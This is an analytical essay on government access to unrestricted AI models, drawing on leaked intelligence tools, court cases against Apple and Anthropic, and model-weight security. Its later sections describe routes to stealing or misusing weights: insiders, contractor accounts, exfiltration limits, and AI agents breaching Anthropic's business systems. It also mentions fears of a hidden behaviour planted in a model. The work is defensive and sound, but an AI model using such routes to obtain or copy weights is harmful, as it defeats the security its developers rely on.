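Official estimates of the damage have grown. In August 2025 the FBI said Salt Typhoon had targeted about 80 countries, and that it had notified at least 600 organisations that the hackers had shown interest in them. The same day CISA (2025) and its partners published an advisory on Chinese hackers who seek long-term access to networks. In February 2026 Michael Machtinger, an FBI cyber official, said Salt Typhoon had stolen information from "well over a million Americans" and that China would presumably keep it for ever. Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data ‘in perpetuity’ for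 later attempts* (2026) reports that nobody had confirmed whether the hackers were out of American networks.

In August, *Stranger Pings* (2026), a report by the House Select Committee on China, found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment and connections in the United States after regulators had revoked or denied their licences. It also found unusual internet routing at the times of notable Chinese hacks, but the timing does not establish that the carriers helped.

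In November Gallagher revealed that CISA had withheld a report it commissioned in 2022, which warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in telephone networks. Senator Ron Wyden said publication would have given Congress time to prevent the hacks. That seems optimistic, because the Journal dates the American intrusions to mid-2023 or earlier, leaving about a year for Congress to pass a law and carriers to comply. One weakness in the CISA report, an old signalling system called SS7, helped the hackers with early reconnaissance, but two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers had not used it to break in.

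The government has also lost surveillance data that it held itself, so moving dangerous access from a company to the state does not necessarily make it safer. On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating strange activity on an unclassified system that stores records of whom its targets call. The intruders came in through a third party and exposed targets' phone numbers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026). The Justice Department classed the breach as a "major incident". The press has reported a suspected link to China, but Nextgov/FCW could not confirm it.

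### EternalBlue: a stolen tool

Agencies also collect exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in software to break into computers. A stored exploit resembles an AI model more closely than a wiretap system does. The exploit and the model are both files that work for anyone who has a copy, and the owner may not notice a theft because the original is still there.

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the file-sharing part of Microsoft Windows. According to the Washington Post, the agency used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools. Microsoft patched the flaw on 14 March 2017, reportedly after the agency warned it, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

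Others used it within weeks. On 12 May the WannaCry ransomware, which the US and British governments later attributed to North Korea, spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted around a third of the hospital trusts in England, where health officials estimated that it led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments. On 27 June Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, which was disguised as ransomware but destroyed data. The attack targeted Ukraine but also crippled international companies such as the shipping line Maersk. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

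EternalBlue was only partly responsible for this. Microsoft had released a patch nearly two months before WannaCry struck, and organisations that had installed it were protected from that attack. NotPetya started from a hijacked update to Ukrainian accounting software and also spread using stolen passwords, which let it reach patched computers. Still, a North Korean and a Russian operation had both used an American tool in attacks within eleven weeks of its publication.

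The US government has never publicly explained how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. Two people who had worked for the NSA went to prison for keeping secret material at home, but prosecutors did not publicly tie either of them to the leak. Some of the tools may also have spread without being stolen. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had used variants of some of the same NSA tools in March 2016, more than a year before they became public. Symantec suspected that the group had rebuilt them after observing an NSA attack. An agency that uses an exploit sends it to the target, who may then learn how it works.

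### Trenchant: the manager who sold the stock

Peter Williams was the general manager of Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for the United States and its closest allies. He had previously worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*). With that experience, he would have seemed well qualified to guard such tools.

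In October 2025 Williams pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. Over three years he had taken at least eight exploits or parts of exploits. According to the Justice Department, Trenchant was meant to sell these "exclusively to the U.S. government and select allies" (quoted in Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2025, *Former L3Harris Trenchant boss pleads guilty to selling zero-day exploits*). CyberScoop reports that details read out in court pointed to Operation Zero as the buyer. Operation Zero is a Russian broker that says it resells exploits to customers outside NATO, including the Russian government.

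In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. He must also forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, a house and luxury goods, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days*. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero the same day. Williams had received about $1.3 million of a possible $4 million, and Trenchant estimated its loss at $35 million.

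The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the tools were. Prosecutors said they could open millions of devices worldwide, including iPhones and Android phones, according to Dataconomy. Williams's lawyer replied that he had sold only those he thought "least likely to create harm", according to Zetter's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. His lawyers also said that the tools were not classified. Outsiders could not judge these claims in March 2026 because it was still unclear which tools he had sold, according to ClearanceJobs' *U.S. Defense Contractor Faces 87 Months in Prison for Selling Secrets* (2026). Trenchant's $35 million estimate measures the company's own loss, which could be large even if nobody used the tools, so it does not settle how dangerous they were.

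The case seriously weakens the argument that dangerous software can be kept safe by giving it only to a few vetted people. Williams was one of those people, and Trenchant did not stop him for about three years.

| Case | Who was meant to have access | How others got it | Time before discovery | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper | unclear | an intruder replaced Q | over three years | unknown |
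| Athens | nobody until Vodafone paid to activate it | intruders switched it on | at least seven months | the prime minister and over 100 others |
| Salt Typhoon | US agencies with court orders | hackers entered the carriers | about five years | over a million Americans, including politicians |
| EternalBlue | the NSA | unknown | unknown | hospitals and companies worldwide |
| Trenchant | the US and its allies | the manager sold the tools | up to three years | uncertain |

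### Crypto AG: a secret that lasted

Some secret access stayed under control for decades. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. The CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought the company in 1970 and had it sell rigged machines whose messages they could read. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the full story in 2020, using internal histories from both agencies.

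The machines let the United States read Iranian messages during the hostage crisis of 1979 and Argentine messages during the Falklands War of 1982. The operation survived several near exposures. In 1986 President Reagan nearly exposed it when he cited intercepted Libyan messages about the bombing of a Berlin nightclub. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who did not know the machines were rigged, and held him for nine months. The Baltimore Sun published much of the story in 1995, but many governments kept buying the machines.

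Crypto AG is the best evidence for NOBUS ("nobody but us"), since no hostile power is known to have exploited its machines. But the secret spread beyond the two agencies that ran the operation. In 2020 the Dutch computer scientist Bart Jacobs described Maximator, a European intelligence alliance whose members shared knowledge of weakened cipher machines. This allowed the Netherlands to read Argentine messages. Swiss intelligence also learned of the operation in the 1990s. These outsiders were friendly, but each added people who could have betrayed the secret.

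The operation's design probably helped it last. A stolen exploit is nearly ready for use, but a rival could not have read the messages just by copying a file. It would have had to understand the weakness, intercept the traffic and employ skilled codebreakers. The Soviet Union and China had such codebreakers but did not buy the machines, so they had less reason to study them.

### Signing keys: secrets that companies guard

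Defenders of exceptional access can also point to the keys Apple and Microsoft use to sign their software. A phone or computer installs a system update only if the update has a valid signature, so anyone who stole the right key could disguise spyware as an official update. These keys would be very valuable to spies, yet there is no public evidence that the main keys for iPhone or Windows updates have leaked.

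Companies usually keep such keys inside tamper-resistant hardware that produces signatures without revealing the key, and use them on their own schedule for planned releases. This avoids much of the conflict that Abelson and colleagues found in key escrow, where thousands of police forces would want secret keys at short notice.

Less well-guarded signing keys have leaked. The makers of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges and came to light in 2010, signed parts of it with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. In 2012 researchers found that the spyware Flame could pose as a Windows update. Like the attackers at Juniper, its makers had got round the secret, in this case Microsoft's key, without stealing it. They had forged a certificate by exploiting an outdated mathematical function.

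The successes suggest that a secret lasts longest when few people use it, it never leaves one place, and a thief would need much more than a copy. A government that wants an unrestricted model for daily work would find it hard to meet all three conditions.

### Known failures and the rate of failure

The five cases in the table don't show that secret access usually gets out, because nobody outside the agencies knows how many secrets were kept.

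Estimating a yearly leak rate means dividing the total number of leaks by the number of secrets times the years agencies held them. The public knows neither figure. If agencies held 50 such secrets for ten years each (500 "secret-years") and five leaks became known, the estimated rate would depend almost entirely on the two assumptions in this table.

| Secret-years | Share of leaks that become public | Total leaks | Yearly risk per secret | Risk over ten years |
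|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | half | 10 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 500 | half | 10 | 2% | 18% |
| 500 | one in ten | 50 | 10% | 65% |

The same five known leaks are compatible with a risk that many governments would accept and with one that hardly any would.

Known cases can mislead in both directions about how often secret access and tools leak. An agency whose tool is still safe has no reason to mention it, so a list of famous cases makes leaks look more common than they are. Crypto AG, for example, became fully public only after the operation had ended. But many leaks also stay hidden. A faulty text message exposed the intruders in Athens, and the Shadow Brokers announced their own theft. More careful thieves would have avoided both kinds of exposure, and a spy service that obtains a rival's tool normally has good reason to keep quiet.

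Researchers have estimated how often outsiders find the same software flaw that someone else is secretly exploiting. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied more than 200 exploits for flaws that the software's makers did not know about. They estimated that outsiders publicly disclosed about 5.7% of such flaws within a year, and that an exploit lasted nearly seven years on average. That yearly risk is moderate, but it becomes substantial over a decade. The estimate excludes theft of the tools and rivals who find a flaw but say nothing. Other people cannot independently find a particular file of model weights as they can a software flaw, although another developer may train an equally capable model.

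Even a reliable leak rate would not be enough to judge the risk, because the harm varies so much between leaks. EternalBlue contributed to billions of dollars of damage, while the public still doesn't know whether the Juniper change harmed anyone. A government that averaged past cases would learn little about its worst one. It would need to know what the particular thing it was storing could do in hostile hands, and whether anyone could disable stolen copies, as Microsoft's patch did for EternalBlue on every computer that installed it.

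## Can a government force a company to make a special version?

No court has finally decided whether a government can make an unwilling company build a version of its product with the protections removed. The FBI came closest in 2016, when it asked a court to make Apple write software to get past an iPhone's passcode, but it dropped the case before the judge ruled on Apple's objections. British law gives ministers a broader power, and Apple is still contesting how they have used it. In the AI dispute, the US government threatened to compel Anthropic but excluded it instead, and two federal courts have reached opposite results on the exclusion.

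### Apple and the San Bernardino iPhone

In December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered his work phone, a county-owned iPhone 5C, but its encryption depended on a passcode that nobody else knew. The operating system made guessing impractical because it required each guess to be entered by hand on the screen, imposed growing delays between guesses, and might erase the data after ten wrong ones.

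On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get round all three obstacles. Apple would have to write a special version of its operating system, sign it with the key that iPhones check before they load system software, and run it on Farook's phone. The FBI could then send guesses electronically, at about 80 milliseconds each, the time the phone's hardware takes to test one. Trying all 10,000 four-digit passcodes would take about 13 minutes, and trying all one million six-digit passcodes would take about 22 hours.

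The order limited the special version to one phone, and Apple could keep the software on its own premises while the FBI sent passcode guesses remotely. The software would check for that phone's unique identifier, and editing the identifier would invalidate Apple's signature, so a stolen copy would have been nearly useless on any other iPhone. An ordinary file of model weights has no comparable check tying it to one device.

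The FBI relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to carry out their work. In 1977 the Supreme Court had used it to make a telephone company help the police record the numbers a suspect dialled. The justices considered how closely the company was connected to the case, whether helping would burden it unreasonably, and whether the police needed the help. The government argued that Apple met every condition because it had designed the phone, writing software was its business, and nobody else could sign the new version.

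Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. The government pointed out that this was a small burden for a company with about 100,000 staff. Apple's better argument was that it would have to create something it had deliberately never made, whereas the telephone company already used such recording devices in its own business. Apple also argued that computer code is speech, so the order would force it to say something it disagreed with.

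Apple's third objection was that the software would be used more than once. The Manhattan district attorney alone had about 175 iPhones he could not unlock. Apple would have had to either keep and guard the software or rebuild it for every new order.

A laboratory that received a similar order would have a weaker argument than Apple did that complying would be a burden, because many laboratories already keep helpful-only models for testing. It would have a stronger argument that the product could be reused, because Apple's software would have opened one phone, while an unrestricted model would answer any question from anyone who had it.

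In a brief that March, the government said that if Apple preferred not to write the software, it could instead hand over its source code and signing key so that the FBI could do the work. Prosecutors presented this as a way to save Apple labour, but it would have been a much larger demand, because the key works for every iPhone. The equivalent for AI would be an order to deliver the weights so that the state could retrain the model itself.

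The only ruling on Apple's main statutory argument came from another court. On 29 February, in a drug case in Brooklyn, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein refused to make Apple extract data from a locked iPhone, even though the phone ran an older operating system and Apple could extract the data without writing a new one. He reasoned that Congress had considered giving the government this kind of power and had not done so, and that courts should not grant it under a general law from 1789. His decision did not bind other courts.

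The government withdrew the San Bernardino case on 28 March, after buying a way into the phone. According to the Washington Post, the seller was Azimuth Security, an Australian company. Azimuth later became part of Trenchant, whose general manager sold hacking tools to a Russian broker. Buying an exploit spared Apple from having to weaken its own product, but it supported a trade in hacking tools that also leak.

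### What the inspector general found

The government had told the court that it could not get into the phone without Apple. In March 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that this was true when officials said it, but that they had not looked very hard for another way in. The FBI unit in charge of the phone had not asked the bureau's own hacking specialists, who believed their tools were reserved for national security cases. The head of the specialists learned of the problem at a meeting on 11 February, five days before the court order, and then called a supplier who was already about 90% of the way to a solution. The supplier demonstrated it in mid-March.

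A senior FBI official told the inspector general she was concerned that the head of the unit in charge had not wanted a technical solution, because he hoped for a ruling against Apple. The inspector general did not find that anyone had lied to the court or to Congress. But the findings damage the government's case, because necessity was one of the conditions the Supreme Court set in 1977. A judge who receives a similar request about an AI model would have good reason to ask what else the agency has tried.

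The All Writs Act is poorly suited to obtaining a military model. It lets a court issue orders in support of a proceeding already before it, such as the execution of a search warrant. An agency that wants a model for its daily work has no such proceeding, so it would need a different law.

### The British notices to Apple

Britain has a law that allows this for encrypted communications. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can serve a company with a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help carry out warrants. A notice can require the company to remove encryption that it applied itself. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the Home Secretary must consider the cost and technical feasibility of complying. The company needs permission to reveal that the notice exists.

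In January 2025 the British government served a notice on Apple that, according to the Washington Post, demanded access to the encrypted backups of users anywhere in the world. The notice targeted Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to most iCloud data only on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot read these backups even if a court orders it to.

In February, Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users instead of building a way in, and said that existing users would eventually have to turn it off. Without the setting, Apple holds the keys to a customer's backups and can hand over the contents in response to a valid order. The government therefore stood to gain access to many British backups without Apple building a special version. But everyone in the country lost the option of stronger protection, including people of no interest to the police.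 The withdrawal also did not satisfy the demand for access to foreign users' data.

American officials objected to that part of the demand, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. The Financial Times reported that the Home Office served a second notice in September, covering only British users. Apple's challenge to the narrower demand is still before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, so it is not yet clear whether a British minister may lawfully require what Apple refused to build.

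Australia's 2018 law lets officials issue notices requiring a company to build a new capability, but forbids any notice that would create a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects a whole class of technology. A weakness introduced only into a particular suspect's device does not count as systemic. A separate AI model for one agency might pass a similar test, because the public version would not change.

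These laws cover access to people's messages and data, so they would be a poor fit for a demand that a model stop refusing requests. But they show how much secrecy matters to a company's bargaining position. Amodei could refuse the Pentagon in a public statement, to which customers, rivals and judges could respond, while Apple could not lawfully tell its British users why it had withdrawn the setting.

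### What Bernstein decided about code

Apple's claim that code is speech goes back to Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley. The State Department told him he needed an export licence to publish it, and he sued. A district judge ruled for him in 1996. The government appealed, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for him, two to one.

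The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The export rules made them ask an official for permission before publishing, gave that official almost unlimited discretion, and provided no prompt court review. The panel found the rules to be an unconstitutional prior restraint. It stressed that it was not saying that all software is speech, and it left open the status of object code, the form of a program that a machine runs and people seldom read.

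The full Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion in *Bernstein* in September 1999, less than five months after it was issued, and agreed to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place, so the case did not settle the matter, though people often cite it as if it had. *Junger v. Daley*, in which another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, is firmer precedent. The next year, a third court held in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* that code is speech, but that the government has more freedom to regulate what the code does.

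### Are weights or safety training speech?

Model weights are harder to defend as speech than Snuffle's source code. People don't read billions of numbers to learn what their author thinks, and a computer uses them much as it uses object code. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. He later filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The two positions are compatible because a company may have no right to publish its weights and still have a right not to be punished for its opinions.

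A compelled-speech claim is more plausible for safety training than for the finished model file. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution of values it wants the model to follow. Its chief science officer, quoted by the D.C. Circuit in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), described these values as "a set of normative principles", including respect for privacy and political freedom. An order to write a different constitution and train a model on it would look quite like compelled speech. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state could not make a web designer create wedding sites whose message she rejected.

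The government would reply that it was buying a tool, and that no analyst who asked a model about a classified document would mistake the answer for Anthropic's opinion. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 2006, when it upheld a requirement that law schools admit military recruiters if they took federal money, because hosting a recruiter did not express the school's agreement. An order to hand over an existing helpful-only model would be even harder to resist on free-speech grounds, since the company would not have to write anything.

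*Bernstein* offers little help with this question, because the government had stopped Bernstein from publishing, whereas Anthropic feared being forced to produce something. No court has ruled on whether retraining a model is speech. Apple made the closest equivalent argument in 2016, but the FBI withdrew before a court ruled on it.

### The Defense Production Act

When Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum in February 2026, one of his two threats was to use the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept defence orders they can fill and to put them ahead of other customers' orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities as national defence requires. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

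The case for using the Defense Production Act on an AI company starts from the Act's broad wording. It covers services as well as goods, and its definition of services includes work needed to develop a critical technology. The government can also point to General Motors, which President Trump ordered in March 2020 to accept contracts for ventilators, a product it did not normally make. But General Motors was already preparing to make them with a specialist firm and did not contest the order, so no court tested how far the power goes.

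The case against it starts from the Act's purpose, which is to decide who gets served first. The Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier turn down a priority order in several situations, unless the department directs otherwise. Three of them bear on AI:

- The buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale".
- The order is for something that the supplier does not supply.
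- The order is for something that the supplier makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years.

How these exceptions apply depends on what the government orders. If it had ordered Claude Gov without the two bans, Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term of sale. But Anthropic had already negotiated looser terms with the department, so its terms evidently varied, which weakens that argument. This order would have given the government its best chance, since the product existed and the department was already using it.

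An order for a retrained model would be much more doubtful. Anthropic could argue that it did not supply a Claude without safety training, and that the power to prioritize an order does not include the power to redesign the product. The government would answer that manufacturers regularly adapt goods to military specifications. They do, but they normally agree to the specifications before signing a contract.

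The third exception fits helpful-only models well, because a laboratory that keeps one for testing has made it for its own use. A company that lends such models to CAISI, the government's testing office, might have weakened that defence, though lending a model for evaluation is very different from selling it. The Act would also not let officials seize the weights, because Congress let the Act's requisition power lapse in 1953.

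Compulsion also has practical problems. In 2016 some Apple engineers told the New York Times that they might resign rather than write the FBI's software. Training a frontier model requires scarce specialists, who could also resign or do the job badly. The Pentagon also said it feared Anthropic might hide something in a new model. A company that trained one under threat of prosecution would have more reason to do this than a willing supplier.

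Hegseth never carried out his threat to invoke the Act, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California later used the threat as evidence against him. Invoking the Act would have meant calling Anthropic essential to national security, and days later he called the company a danger.

### Why Anthropic went to two courts

After the talks failed, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers sensitive military systems, and a company can challenge its use in an ordinary federal court. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from a 2018 act on buying information technology. Congress required challenges under that law to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore sued in both courts on the same day.

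Section 3252 requires a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system, while § 4713 requires only a risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" one. The second definition is easier to apply to an American company with inconvenient contract terms.

### The August ruling: punishment for speech

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public. Their own words were the main evidence. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had written in a memorandum that the risk had grown as the company became more hostile in the press. Private negotiations had stayed polite.

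She also found the official reasons inadequate. By then the government had abandoned its main technical claim, that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. The regulations required a risk assessment from the department's intelligence chief, but the department used one by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters listed none.

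Courts give the government more room to react to a contractor's speech when it acts as a customer than when it uses its power to govern. Lin held that these measures used that power, because Trump's ban covered agencies with no military role and Hegseth's covered contractors' dealings with Anthropic outside their military work. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

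Lin left the department free to choose another supplier, and she rejected the claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, still thought she had gone too far. He argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that she gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to forbid a defence contractor to use Claude in non-military work.

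### The September ruling: a lawful exclusion

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under § 4713 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a security risk. The same three judges had already refused in April to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in wartime procurement, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

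Lin had asked whether Anthropic could access a model after delivery, but Katsas, writing for the majority, emphasised what the company puts into the model beforehand. Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", he wrote, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

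| Question | District court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | § 3252: risk from "an adversary" | § 4713: risk from "any person" |
| What worried the court about the technology? | little, since Anthropic cannot reach deployed models | restrictions trained into the model |
| Why did the government act? | to punish public criticism | because Anthropic refused a contract term |
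| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | no, it should have had one first | yes, prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Result | most of the measures were unlawful | the exclusion stands |

The different laws explain some of this disagreement, but not the conflict over motive. Both courts reviewed decisions Hegseth made in the same few days, for largely the same stated reasons. Lin's account fits the public insults better. The majority can fairly answer that the department had demanded the same contract term for months, and that Anthropic had refused it.

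If a refusal that a developer builds in openly can count towards a supply-chain risk, the majority's point about training could apply to any laboratory that trains its models to refuse, not only Anthropic. The law limits this, because the agency must also find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. CCIA had supported Anthropic in the case, but the uncertainty is real. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to other threats.

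Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas and Rao were more troubled by the model itself, which Rao called "a fundamental black box". Their worry applies to every large language model, including those the department bought instead.

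Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the petition because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that forecast. If the full court takes the case, the panel's judgment will ordinarily lapse until the judges decide again.

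### Refusing to buy, penalising refusal and compelling creation

The law treats these as three separate powers, though officials used the threat of all three against Anthropic within a week.

The government's most secure power is the power to refuse to buy. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that the government, like a private buyer, may decide whom it deals with and on what terms. An agency can therefore make "any lawful use" a condition of purchase, or ask for a model that refuses less, and buy from another company if the first one declines. The main constitutional limit is that an agency may not end a contract merely to punish a supplier for its opinions, and even then courts weigh the supplier's speech against the agency's needs.

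How far the government may penalise a refusal is still disputed. Hegseth's ban on all dealings with Anthropic was plainly a penalty, because it was meant to take away the company's private customers. An exclusion under § 4713 is closer to a refusal to buy, but it also stops other contractors from using the company in their work for the agency. The D.C. Circuit has allowed the exclusion but did not endorse the wider ban, which no statute authorised.

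The power to compel a company to create something is the least tested of the three. To get a model at steps 2 to 5 on the scale of access, from one that refuses less to an unrestricted variant held by the state, an American agency facing an unwilling developer would have to rely on a reading of the Defense Production Act that no court has approved. But the agency might not need to use compulsion, because a company that stands to lose billions of dollars may agree to build a version that no law could force it to build. The rehearing in Washington could therefore affect how often governments get special versions, even though nobody in the case has been ordered to make one.

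## Can an unrestricted variant be kept secure?

Once an unrestricted variant exists, four things can go wrong. Someone may steal the weights, or use the model without permission and without taking the weights. People with permission may misuse it. The model may also behave in ways nobody wanted, because removing its safety training changed more than its refusals. Guards and network monitoring can do a lot to prevent theft and unauthorised use, but very little to prevent misuse by an official with a valid password or unwanted behaviour by the model itself.

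Theft of the model file is the hardest breach to undo. The operator of a hosted model can close an intruder's account, but nobody can recall a copied file. The owner may not even notice the theft, as SecurityWeek points out.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of the problem use a scale from a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They then defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a laboratory at that level could probably stop.

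| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | an amateur | one person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | a professional looking for easy targets | one person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | a crime syndicate or an insider | ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | a leading intelligence agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
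| SL5 | the same agency on one of its top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Model weights are easier to protect because they are so large. A model's replies are short text, so a data centre can cap its outgoing data rate without disrupting users. If the weights take up a terabyte and the cap is one megabyte a second, copying them out takes nearly twelve days, during which somebody may notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025.

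A cap on network traffic does not stop an employee from walking out with a disk. Nevo and colleagues therefore also recommended storing the weights in few places and giving few people access to them. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own machines, including laptops, but expected laboratories to confine them increasingly to data centres. A state that wants an unrestricted variant for daily work would make these limits harder to keep, because it would probably want the model on several networks and available to many staff.

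### Where laboratories and classified networks stand

Laboratories seldom publish where they stand on this scale, so outsiders have to infer it. The most recent clue is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of 43 security requirements published in March and last updated in June. It aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and starts with buildings, hardware and staff, which take years to plan. This timetable suggests that the leading laboratories have not yet reached SL5.

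When Anthropic tightened its security under its own policy in May 2025, it did not claim to be able to stop state-sponsored groups that specifically targeted it. That standard corresponds roughly to SL3. The company may have improved since then, but a foreign intelligence agency would make an unrestricted variant of a leading model a priority.

A classified government network may not be a safer place for an unrestricted variant, even though such networks are usually cut off from the public internet and their users have security clearances. In June 2026 an American official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours, during tests with US intelligence agencies. The official added that the model had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model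 found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Senator Mark Warner had gone further, telling a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" and citing the head of the NSA as his source.

The official's version is more careful and probably more reliable. The Next Web (2026) treated the exercise as a demonstration of speed, not as evidence of a breach, and a test that finds flaws also lets the system's owner fix them. Still, labeling something secret does not guarantee SL5 protection. The NSA lost control of EternalBlue even though it had strong reasons to guard it.

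### Three incidents in 2026

There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen a leading laboratory's newest weights. Three incidents in 2026 show what outsiders and insiders got close to, and how close they got.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and restricted it to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. A small group from a private online forum began using it the same day, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by SiliconANGLE (2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group also guessed the model's location using information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up (Fortune, 2026). The group still had access when Bloomberg published the story two weeks later, and had reportedly used the model regularly, but not for cyberattacks.

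Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond one vendor's systems, according to The Next Web. The group therefore used the model but, as far as anyone knows, did not obtain a copy. That is much better than a theft, because Anthropic could end the group's access. But Anthropic was responding to a journalist's report, which suggests that its own monitoring had missed the group. Strangers who got into a hosted unrestricted variant in the same way would face no refusals or filters.

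Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, reported that its AI agents took under twelve hours to enter Anthropic's business systems in October. The agents exploited other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), Cathedral says they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic says they never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations.

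Both companies have an interest in how the incident is described. Cathedral, which investors value at $1.4 billion, works for at least three federal agencies and benefits from an alarming result. Anthropic accused it of overstating the danger, and told the Washington Post that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to a supplier's software. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) also reports Anthropic's statement that its monitoring flagged some of the activity and that it cut off access the same day. If all of that is correct, the inner defences held. But a thief can use internal messages to learn who works with the weights and whom to approach.

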